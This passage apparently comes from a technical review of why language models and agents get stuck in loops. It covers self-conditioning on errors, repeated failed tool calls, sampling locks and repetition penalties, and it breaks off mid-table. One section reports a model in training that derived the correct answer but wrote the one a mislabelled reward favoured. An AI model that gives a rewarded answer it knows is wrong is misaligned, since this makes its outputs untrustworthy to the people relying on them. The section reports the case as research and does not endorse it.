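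A long enough loop can trap even a model that would otherwise have avoided it. Later in the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly found the three sets of digits it needed for one case, but it kept checking them instead of moving on. Pipis and colleagues gave the response up to that point to its teacher, QwQ-32B. The teacher had corrected the student's earlier mistake every time, but all five of its greedy continuations from this point got stuck in the same loop.

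## Getting stuck on mistakes, topics and behaviours

Text in the context can make a model repeat the same words. It might also lead the model to keep making errors, calling a tool that doesn't work or returning to one subject, even if the wording changes every time.

A model can also behave the same way throughout a conversation without a feedback loop. It may be bad at the task, it may have picked up a habit in training, or the program that runs it may keep putting it in the same situation. To test for feedback, researchers can change the earlier output and leave everything else alone, as they did when they inserted "purple" into a speech model's conversation. If the later output changes, the earlier output was at least part of the cause.

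### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran this kind of experiment on a very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result.

If a model got each turn right with the same probability *p*, it would complete *t* turns without a mistake with probability $p^t$. The number of turns at which this falls to one half is

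$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per turn, the chance of a flawless run falls to half after about 69 turns, and at 99.9% it does so after about 693. Real models did much worse than their first-turn accuracy suggested. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below half within 15 turns.

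The models made new mistakes more often as the conversation went on, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its last reported total, even if that total was wrong, and accuracy still fell.

To test whether the growing context caused the drop in accuracy, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length did matter. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

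Larger models handled long histories better but were no better at handling errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters each, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but became less accurate as the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models predict the most likely continuation, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from the context, including patterns of mistakes. Yan and colleagues similarly found stronger self-reinforcement in larger models.

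Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than continue the pattern. Or the system may have protected them by dropping the reasoning from earlier turns, so that each turn starts afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, which fits either explanation. Writing out the steps wasn't enough by itself, because ordinary models prompted to do so still made more mistakes when earlier answers were wrong.

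Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better, though this is possible only because keeping a running total doesn't require the older turns. Dropping those turns also shortens the context, so it's unclear from the improvement how much of the harm came from the errors.

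The experiment with altered histories is strong evidence of feedback. The researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves, but a model's own mistakes enter the context in the same form. The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker, because agents (models that act through tools) might fail simply because they can't do the task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of agents' failures on three benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning.

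### Wrong answers that keep their influence

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested whether models ignore a mistake once they have identified it. They showed models a failed attempt at a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The attempts came from three of the stronger open models on each task. The problems were moderately hard, meaning that those models had solved each one at least twice and failed it at least twice.

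The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 16 answers per problem.

| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to study what the models took from the failed attempts. In this game, players combine four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Every solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches meet. The difference between two solutions is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written without seeing one. The models were reusing the wrong attempt's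 structure, which a filter for repeated phrases wouldn't catch.

Even when the models were told outright that the attempt was wrong, their accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks, and their new solutions still resembled the bad one.

Cheng and colleagues then looked only at responses in which the model had judged the earlier attempt incorrect. The two Nemotron models largely recovered, and sometimes did better than with no earlier attempt. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. On the tournament problems, it was right in 33.9% of these responses, compared with 58.6% without an earlier attempt. The two figures cover different sets of responses, but selecting cases where the model had spotted the error should have raised the first figure. So at least some models can recognise a mistake and still be influenced by it.

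Part of the drop in GPT-OSS-20B's score seems to come from the instruction to check the attempt, rather than from the attempt itself. Without that instruction, the model scored 42.3% after one wrong attempt, about twice its score with the instruction.

Most of these tests used other models' mistakes, so they show that the context matters but not that a model gets stuck on its own mistakes. In one exception, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and its accuracy gradually declined. If the previous answers had no influence, accuracy would have stayed level. Taking a majority vote among independent answers from the same model raised accuracy.

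Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged an attempt wrong. Its accuracy after a wrong attempt rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of problems but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on another. The trained model was also worse at using correct attempts. Because correct earlier text is useful, it is hard to remove only the influence of mistakes.

### Repeating the same wrong choice

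Unlike Sinha and colleagues, who measured whether a model made any mistake, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) measured in *Pigeonholing* whether it repeated the same one. They gave seven small open models graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In the conversation history, the user had already asked the question several times, and the model had apparently given the same wrong answer each time.

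A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would repeat the earlier error a third of the time. The table shows how often wrong answers from five of the models repeated it. The last two columns show the entropy of the models' answers over 50 attempts, which would be 2 bits if they chose all four options equally often.

| Model | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | Entropy, no copies | Entropy, 10 copies |
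|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 99% | 0.86 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 65% | 75% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 72% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 90% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

After ten copies, more than 75% of the wrong answers from all seven models repeated the earlier error. The models also became more consistent in their answers, whether right or wrong. Xu and colleagues saw a very similar pattern when they pasted sentences into a context, but with tokens rather than whole answers.

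Nam and colleagues picked the wrong option at random, so a model's prior leaning towards that answer can't explain the result. Being good at a question also gave a model little protection, since its accuracy before seeing the errors was only weakly related to its accuracy afterwards.

The effect also occurs in larger models and with behaviours other than mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally gave about 49 different responses in 50 attempts at a question from real users. When its context contained five copies of one of its earlier responses, it gave about 8. In another test, three leading models chose sides on controversial claims. They reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the conversation history showed them taking the opposite side, and in 18% when the user took the opposite side. Without either influence, they departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time.

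The set-up may exaggerate the effect. A user who asks the same question six times and never objects to the answer is unusual, and that history could reasonably indicate that the user wants the same answer again.

Nam and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on conversations that contained artificial errors. The trained models were much more accurate when the history contained planted wrong answers, but they didn't reliably get better at correcting their own wrong answers over several attempts. The planted errors mostly led models away from answers they could otherwise find, whereas a model that makes its own mistake may be unable to find a better answer.

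### Agents that repeat a failed action

An agent has an advantage over a model that only answers questions, because its tools can report errors. The program that runs the agent, called a harness, usually adds the failed call and the error message to the context and lets the model try again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured whether this makes the model less likely to repeat the failed call.

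For a context *C*, a call *a* that fails and the resulting message *o*, Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the whole call. A positive gain means that the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, as intended. In six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the gain was negative. The record made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as probable on average. Among four candidate calls, the failed one went from a probability of 0.06 to 0.54.

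The record contains both the text of the call and an error message saying that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and measured the probability of a repeat again. The call's text accounted for 83% of the increase. In the smallest model, it raised the log-probability of the call by 21.7, and the error message added another 2.2. When the models repaired Python programs instead, the error message slightly lowered the probability of a repeat, but the copied text raised it by many times as much.

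A second identical failure raised the log-probability by another 3.3, and a third brought the total rise to 4.0, so the effect levels off much as it does for sentences. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the effect. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed about three-quarters of it, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well.

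Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks under greedy decoding.

| What the harness did with a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it with its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat it | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced it with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Kept it but blocked the same text | 8% | 42% |
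| Deleted it | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed call produced by far the most repetition, even though it should have removed the feedback. Deletion returns the context to exactly what it was before the call, so with greedy decoding the model writes the same call again. Random sampling would have given the model a chance to do something else.

So the same behaviour had two causes. The model's own output made a repeat more likely when the harness kept the call, but when the harness deleted it, the deletion caused the loop. Stopping the repetition didn't help the agent solve more tasks, probably because the model was too weak to find a better call. With only 24 tasks, most of the differences in success could be due to chance.

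It is unclear how much of this applies to larger agents. Within a family, the larger models copied failed calls less. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on it because dropping a single model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

### When the mistake is no longer just text

A wrong answer in a conversation does no harm once it leaves the context. But an agent may also have booked the wrong venue or changed a database by mistake, and deleting the record doesn't undo that. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this case with much stronger models in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

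In 319 planning tasks, the researchers stopped an agent partway through, after it had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from the same point, with different versions of the history. The researchers measured how many of the next few entries were correct at the end.

- With the original history, 50% were correct.
- With a history rewritten to show that the agent had entered the right value, 44% were correct.
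- With the original history and a note pointing out the error and giving the right value, 66% were correct.
- With the original history and a note of the same length that contained no information, 51% were correct.

The rewritten history did harm even though it contained the right value in place of the wrong one, which suggests that the models weren't merely copying what they saw. It probably did harm because it marked the entry as finished when it still needed fixing. That can't be the whole explanation, since more of the loss came from other entries. The benefit of the truthful note is less surprising, because most of it came from the entry whose answer the note supplied.

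A second experiment varied the state of a database as well as the agent's history. The researchers stopped an agent just after it had written to the database. They then chose whether the confirmation in its history reported success or failure, and whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often the model that took over completed the whole task.

| | Change missing | Change present |
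|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |

A false report of success or failure lowered the success rate and could also make an agent repeat itself. In tasks where the change added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same record again 51% of the time if the history wrongly reported failure, compared with 4% if it correctly reported success. The false message caused the repetition, which was a sensible response to it, even though the agent looks stuck.

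These results are consistent with those of Sinha and colleagues. In the running-total task, the errors existed only in the history, so correcting it removed them. In the planning tasks, the history also showed the agent what it still had to fix. The experiments provide less evidence about feedback from a model's own output, because most of the histories came from other models. Pakhomov and colleagues also limited the number of steps, and 71% of the planning runs used them all, so some agents might have recovered with more steps.

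### Adding and removing the same change

An agent can get stuck in a loop even when it sees none of its earlier actions. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked a model to find and fix bugs in a program, showing it only the current version each time. They tested two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, on C++ solutions to 20 competition problems.

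The models often flagged correct programs as buggy. When Gemini started from a correct program and made one small edit at a time under greedy decoding, its edits broke working programs 29% of the time and repaired broken ones only 6% of the time.

Some runs ended in a loop where the model kept undoing and redoing the same change. In one of them, a program multiplied a value by `l - k + 1`. Gemini removed the `+ 1`, although its explanation supported keeping it. When shown the new version, it reported that the calculation was wrong and put the `+ 1` back, which restored the original program. These cycles were much more common when the model made small edits than when it rewrote the whole file. Rewriting may make it easier to keep the program consistent.

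The model's output feeds back here because each version of the program becomes the next input, but nothing grows stronger with repetition. As with the simplified generator in Fu and colleagues' theory, the cycle is complete as soon as any version recurs. It continues because the model has a constant tendency to flag both versions as buggy.

Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activations that corresponds to this tendency. They asked the model whether each program had a bug and collected two sets, $\mathcal{P}$ where it was more than 90% sure of a bug and $\mathcal{N}$ where it was more than 90% sure there was none. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations *h* at the last token of the prompt:

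$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal{P}} h(C) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal{N}} h(C)$$

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model runs makes it more or less likely to report bugs. With a multiple of −0.5, the model stopped editing entirely, so it left correct programs intact but no longer repaired broken ones. With a more negative multiple, it even said that a program printing "Hello, Word!" was correct. The vector therefore controls how readily the model reports a bug, not how well it can detect one.

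This supports the explanation that a standing tendency drives the cycle, because changing the tendency stopped the cycle while the history stayed the same. It doesn't show that steering could fix an agent, since an agent has to stop editing good code but keep repairing bad code.

### Switching between two answers

A model can also get stuck between two answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this answer thrashing. While working out the area of a triangle during training, the model repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but wrote 48, noticed the error and corrected it, only to write 48 again. It showed growing signs of distress, such as writing that a demon had possessed it. Its final response derived 24 but gave 48 as the answer.

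Training had rewarded the model for writing 48, because the problem was labelled with that wrong answer. This therefore isn't a clear case of feedback, in which each 48 in the context makes the next more likely. Anthropic often saw the behaviour on problems with this kind of labelling error. When researchers traced which internal features had contributed to the answer, they found one that promoted "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem, so the model's repeated attempts can't have activated it.

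So the bias towards 48 came from the weights, like OpenAI's goblins, and competed with the correct calculation in the context. Gemma 4's endless doubts about an episode title were different, because the model couldn't settle on any answer. The repeated 48s may have strengthened the bias, but the analysis doesn't test this. One way to test it would be to remove them from the context and measure the probability of 48 again. The tracing also covers only one transcript.

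Anthropic didn't see this kind of distress in ordinary trial use, which is consistent with faulty training labels being the cause. Opus 4.5 had shown the same behaviour, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also has a section on it.

### Moods and topics

A mood like the distress in these transcripts might sustain itself, with each frustrated sentence making the next more likely. Anthropic found that internal features related to panic, frustration and apologising for mistakes were active during answer thrashing. The frustration feature was also active when the model tried to solve an integral and every method led back to the equation *I* = *I*.

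These features are weak evidence for a self-sustaining mood. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, so it may only track difficulty. In the integral problem, the algebra itself kept returning the model to the same point, so the model's writing could sound frustrated even without feedback. Anthropic reports only when the features were active and gives no results from changing them.

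Google's Gemini produced a better-known example in August 2025. Users posted transcripts in which it failed at a programming task and then called itself a disgrace over and over. A Google product lead described this as a looping bug. The exact repetition suggests self-reinforcement, at least towards the end. Self-reinforcement doesn't explain why Gemini first responded to failure with self-criticism, but a tendency from training could.

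Whole conversations can also drift towards one topic. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that when two copies of the model talked freely to each other, they usually turned to consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes, and sometimes ended in near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend towards from many starting points.

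Feedback is plausible because each copy reads the other's output, and there is no person to change the subject. If one copy writes something slightly more spiritual, the other has more spiritual text to continue. But the two copies also have the same weights, so if the model has a mild tendency towards spiritual topics, both copies have it, and they would reach those topics without any reinforcement.

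Later measurements show that training affects how often Claude models bring up spiritual themes. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in about 2,400 test conversations each, which another model ran and scored. Opus 4.6 was less likely to produce unprompted prayers, mantras or spiritual statements about the cosmos. The scenarios were the same, so the difference must come from the models. Yet during Opus 4.6's training, an internal feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across a wide range of tests, so what a model represents internally and what it writes can change in different ways.

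A difference in training doesn't rule out feedback, because training also determines how strongly a model responds to earlier text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an experiment like Sinha and colleagues', which altered the history the model saw. They could replace the spiritual passages in a conversation with neutral ones of the same length and let the models continue. If the conversation returned to the theme just as quickly, the models' preferences would be enough to explain it. If it took much longer, the earlier passages were helping to keep the conversation on that theme.

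## Sampling rules and repetition penalties

A verbatim loop is easier to interrupt than a conversation that keeps drifting back to one theme, because the conversation's wording changes each time. The next token in a verbatim loop is predictable, so developers can calculate the chance that the model will write something else. They can raise that chance by changing the sampling rule or the token scores it uses, without altering the network.

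### The chance of leaving a loop

Chen and Wang start from a loop that already exists and work out how long it will last. Suppose that the repeating unit has *L* tokens and that the context contains *n* copies of it. Let $q_{n,l}$ be the probability that the system picks the loop's *l*-th token when its turn comes. The model completes another copy only if it picks every one of these tokens, which happens with probability

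$$Q_n = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_{n,l}$$

After *k* copies, the chance of at least *m* more is $Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \dots \times Q_{k+m-1}$. Only one text is possible as long as the model stays in the loop, so a single pass of the network over that text gives every probability in the product.

If a model repeats each token of a ten-token unit with probability 0.99, it completes another copy of the unit with probability $Q = 0.904$. If $Q$ stays constant, the expected number of further copies is $Q/(1-Q)$, or about 9.5. At 0.999 per token, $Q$ is 0.990 and the expected number rises to about 99. In a real loop, self-reinforcement usually makes the model less likely to leave with each copy.

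Sampling from all the tokens always leaves some chance of escaping the loop, but that chance can be tiny. After 200 copies of a sentence, the typical chance of escaping during the next copy ranged from one in ten for Llama-3.2-3B to about one in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B.

### How truncation removes the exit

Truncation sampling discards unlikely tokens, which are the only tokens that can end a loop. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a loop token with a probability of 0.99 reaches the threshold alone, so the sampler drops every other token and always picks that one. Both loops in the example would therefore continue until the model reaches its output limit, instead of ending after 9.5 or 99 copies.

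Chen and Wang call this a lock. Whether a position locks depends on the sampling rule and on *q*, the probability the model assigns to the loop's next token.

| Sampling rule | When a position locks |
|---|---|
| Random sampling from all tokens | Never |
| Greedy decoding | The loop's token is more probable than any other |
| Top-p, with a threshold $\pi$ above 0.5 | *q* is at least $\pi$ |
| Min-p, with a ratio $\beta$ | Every other token has a probability below $\beta q$ |

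Min-p keeps each token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.1 and the top token's probability, *q*, is 0.99, the cut-off is 0.099. All the other tokens together have only 0.01, so min-p also locks, leaving only the top token to sample. Neither min-p nor top-p is always safer. If *q* is 0.85 and no other token has more than 0.05, min-p locks but top-p 0.9 doesn't. If *q* is 0.905 and a single other token has the remaining 0.095, top-p 0.9 locks but min-p doesn't.

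If even one position in a loop is unlocked, the model has a chance to leave on every cycle, so a loop is inescapable only if all its positions are locked.

The order of the steps matters as well. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, truncates first and applies the temperature afterwards. If only one token is left, its probability is 1 at any temperature, so a higher temperature can't open a lock. Hugging Face's Transformers library applies the temperature first. In that order, with a temperature *T* of 1 or less, a position is certain to lock when

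$$\mathrm{logit}(q) \ge T\,\mathrm{logit}(\pi), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With top-p 0.9, a position locks when its most likely token has a probability of at least 0.9, because top-p then removes every other token. If temperature is applied first, a temperature of 0.7 lowers this threshold to 0.823, while at 1.5 no position with a probability below 0.964 can lock. Raising the temperature is only a stopgap for reasoning models with large errors in learning. In llama.cpp, it does nothing for a loop that has locked, because the default order applies temperature after top-p.

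### How soon real models lock

Chen and Wang measured eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They pasted in up to 200 copies of sentences from the English and Chinese Wikipedias and of hand-written dialogue, list items and code. The log-odds of the next token rose steeply over the first few copies, then mostly kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the median log-odds were about 6 in Llama-3.2-3B, a probability of 0.998, and about 18 in Gemma-2-9B, which leaves a probability of roughly 15 in a billion for all other tokens combined.

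The typical token had a probability above 0.9 after a single copy, but it took 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model, for half of the sentences to have every token above that level. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the repeated units stayed locked throughout the last ten copies measured, compared with 85% to 100% under min-p 0.1.

Locks don't explain every long loop, though. Chen and Wang also let two models write freely in response to prompts for structured output, 360 times each, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 54 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until the limit. With a temperature of 0.6 and no truncation, which makes locks impossible, 53 and 40 still did. A model can always leave a loop when there is no truncation, but the chance can be so small that it rarely happens within the token limit.

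At a temperature of 1 without truncation, the numbers fell to 24 and 0. But Llama then produced only 46.7% of the requested list items, down from 66.1%. Removing truncation makes the rest of the text worse, so most developers keep it and add a repetition penalty.

### Penalties with a ceiling and penalties without one

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the number of times the token has appeared. Both act before truncation.

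Subtracting *d* from the loop token's logit lowers its log-odds by at most *d*, so the position stays locked under top-p whenever

$$\mathrm{logit}(q) - d \ge \mathrm{logit}(\pi)$$

With top-p 0.9, a position locks when its top token reaches a probability of 0.9, or log-odds of 2.2, because sampling can then pick only that token. A token with a probability of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, so unlocking it takes a penalty of more than 4.7. A presence penalty of 1 raises the locking threshold only to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9945. As the loop continues, its token probabilities pass the new threshold too, and it locks again.

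A frequency penalty can keep up with a strengthening loop because it grows with every copy. At 0.5 per occurrence, with every occurrence counted, the penalty after ten copies exceeds the 4.7 needed to break the loop. But llama.cpp by default counts only the last 64 tokens. A token that occurs once in a ten-token loop appears at most seven times in that window, so its penalty never exceeds 3.5, which is too low to break the loop.

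The table shows the share of repeated units that stayed locked under top-p 0.9 with each penalty, as a range from the lowest to the highest of the eleven models.

| Penalty added to top-p 0.9 | Units that stayed locked |
|---|---|
| None | 71–100% |
| Presence, 1.0 | 19–100% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | 7–99% |
| Frequency, whole context | 0% |

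Gemma-2-2B produced the low end of all three middle ranges. In the other ten models, these penalties left 31% to 100% of the units locked.

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of all tokens that have already appeared, including those outside the loop, so a model that leaves the loop mainly moves to tokens it hasn't used yet. With a frequency penalty of only 0.1 over the whole output, the number of Llama's loops that ran to the limit fell from 54 to 7, but the share of requested items it produced also fell, from 66.1% to 43.3%.

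The damage is worse in long chains of reasoning. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) tested frequency penalties from 0.1 to 1.0 on the reasoning model QwQ-32B. After thousands of tokens, the penalty on spaces, full stops and other essential tokens was so large that the model could hardly use them. It then repeated one token until the penalty made that token too unlikely, and did the same with another. Depending on the settings, up to 59.6% of its answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ended in this kind of repetition. A growing penalty guarantees that the model will leave a given loop, but the text that follows may still make no sense.

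### The multiplicative penalty and its arbitrary zero

Many open-source programs offer a third kind of penalty, usually just called the repetition penalty. It rescales the logit *z* of each token that has appeared, using a strength $\theta$ that is typically between 1.1 and 1.3:

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

The formula has two cases because dividing a negative logit would raise it, making the token more likely. The penalty doesn't grow if the token appears again.

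Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, found that the multiplicative penalty's effect depends on where zero lies on the logit scale. Training doesn't determine this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose a repeated token has a logit of 4, an unused token has 3, and $\theta$ is 1.3. The penalty lowers the 4 to 3.08, so the repeated token still has the higher logit. If we add 10 to every logit, the model's original probabilities stay the same, but the penalty now lowers 14 to 10.8, below the unused token's 13.

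Hollows tested this on five models by adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in another. Without a penalty, greedy decoding gave identical text in both runs. With the multiplicative penalty at 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed, mostly because one early difference changes the text that follows. With a presence penalty, no tokens differed. The position of zero among the logits also varies widely between real models. The share of already-used tokens with positive logits was 17% in GPT-2 and 95% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so a penalty setting that works well on one model is a poor guide to what will work on another.

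The penalty also can't distinguish a loop from repetition that a format requires. JSON, a common format for data records, needs the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON objects for 200 real-world schemas, which specify the fields an object must have. Without a penalty, 97% of the objects were valid. With a penalty of 1.1, 95.5% were valid, and with a penalty of 1.3, only 23% were.

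The drop is steep because the penalty lowers a positive logit $z$ by $z(1 - 1/\theta)$. This model's top logit is typically about 25. At $\theta = 1.1$, the penalty subtracts 2.3, enough for an unused token to overtake one with a 90% probability. At 1.3, it subtracts 5.8, and an unused token can overtake one with a 99.6% probability. Counting only recent tokens doesn't help. With llama.cpp's default 64-token window, only 12% of the objects were valid at 1.3, compared with 29% when the penalty counted all tokens, because the window is full of punctuation that the model needs next.

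One repair is to apply the penalty to log-probabilities, which don't change when a constant is added to every logit. This raises each used token's probability to the power of $\theta$ before the softmax rescales the result. At equal strength, the share of valid JSON outputs returned to 97%. But powers barely change numbers close to 1. A probability of 0.999 becomes 0.9987 at $\theta = 1.3$, so this version is weakest when a loop has taken hold. On four of seven models, no strength up to 10 suppressed repetition as much as the ordinary version does at 1.15.

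### Code with invented names

Program code also has to reuse names. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B, one of the models that got stuck on lists, for a long Rust program that displays the state of an AI server. They ran the prompt 30 times at each penalty setting. With no penalty or a penalty of 1.15, every program was sound up to the point where it stopped. At 1.30, 22 of the 30 programs reached the output limit, and at least 20 of those had decayed into code that wouldn't compile.

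The model was writing Rust programs that needed the `writeln!` macro many times. Once the model had used it, the penalty lowered the macro's score, and the model wrote `writable!` instead, which doesn't exist. Each attempt to repair the code used more of the correct names, so the penalty lowered their scores too. The model's refusals changed in the same way, to phrases such as "I cannot help with thus".

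The 31-billion-parameter version wrote clean code at all three settings. It may favor the correct names strongly enough to choose them despite the penalty, but Lazaridis and colleagues didn't measure the logits, and they tried only one prompt. The evidence that a penalty of 1.15 is safe also comes from that one prompt.

A milder penalty can also replace one kind of repetition with another. Lazaridis and colleagues ran the larger Gemma models on three list prompts that often cause loops, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The table shows how the 48 runs at each setting ended.

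| Model and penalty | Verbatim loop | Soft loop | Still correcting itself at the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, none | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 26B, none | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 26B, 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |

In the 31B model, the penalty removed most of the verbatim loops but barely increased the number of runs that finished. The model still couldn't produce the titles of the episodes it had to list, and its expressions of doubt became more varied. The 26B model, however, finished about twice as often with the penalty. Lazaridis and colleagues cite the penalty's side effects as a reason to edit the model's weights instead.

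### Penalising the continuation instead of the word

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", lowers a candidate token's score only if the token would continue a sequence that has appeared before. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and llama.cpp and several other programs now include it.

1. It searches the context for earlier places where this token occurred.
2. It counts how many tokens before each of those places match the end of the current text, and takes the longest match, *M*.
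3. If *M* is at least an allowed length *a*, it subtracts $\lambda b^{M-a}$ from the token's logit.

The usual values are $\lambda$ = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2. Suppose each word is one token, and a model has written "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" once and starts to write it again. After "The quick", the penalty on "brown" is 0.8. It rises to 1.4 for "fox" and 23 for "dog". The word "fox" is not penalized in any other sentence.

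*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compares DRY with the older penalties on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It measures how often a new token extends a copied passage of at least four tokens.

| Method | Tokens that extended a copied passage |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% |
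| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeating any four tokens | 4.3% |

A placebo that changed the scores of random tokens as often as DRY does left the rate at 12.1%, so the benefit comes from matching sequences and not just from disturbing the model. DRY also roughly halved the rate in a 70-billion and a 120-billion-parameter model. In two of the models, the common sampling settings of temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 raised the rate from 10.6% to 13.6%, as we would expect from the lock criteria, and adding DRY lowered it to 7.9%.

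In 600 blind comparisons of outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, readers preferred DRY for avoiding loops in 48% of cases and the unpenalised text in 7%. When they compared DRY with the older multiplicative penalty at 1.15, they preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of cases and the multiplicative penalty's in 8%, and they often said the multiplicative penalty had broken bulleted lists.

These results are better evidence about repetition in general than about getting stuck. The outputs were at most 256 tokens long, too short to show loops that run for thousands of tokens. The measure counts exactly the event that DRY penalises, and it counts copying as a fault even when the prompt called for it.

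### The loops that DRY misses

Some text repeats by design, such as speakers' names and table rows. To allow for this, DRY treats some characters as sequence breakers, by default the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match can't extend back past a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers themselves. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers, the share of steps at which DRY penalised a token the format needed rose from 1.2% to 28.4%.

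But the breakers also put a ceiling on the penalty. Let *g* be the largest number of tokens in a row, anywhere in the loop, without a breaker. The last token in that run has only *g* − 1 tokens before it that can count towards the match. Chen and Wang proved that the penalty therefore never exceeds

$$D_g = \lambda b^{\,g-1-a}$$

and that it is zero if *g* is no larger than *a*. In a record such as `{"name": "Volans"}`, the quotation marks and the colon leave runs of only one or two tokens. The model could write it a thousand times without DRY ever acting.

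To test this, Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every *g* tokens in ordinary sentences. They counted how many of the units that locked under top-p 0.9 stayed locked when they added the DRY repetition penalty.

| Tokens between colons (*g*) | Largest possible penalty | Units that stayed locked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
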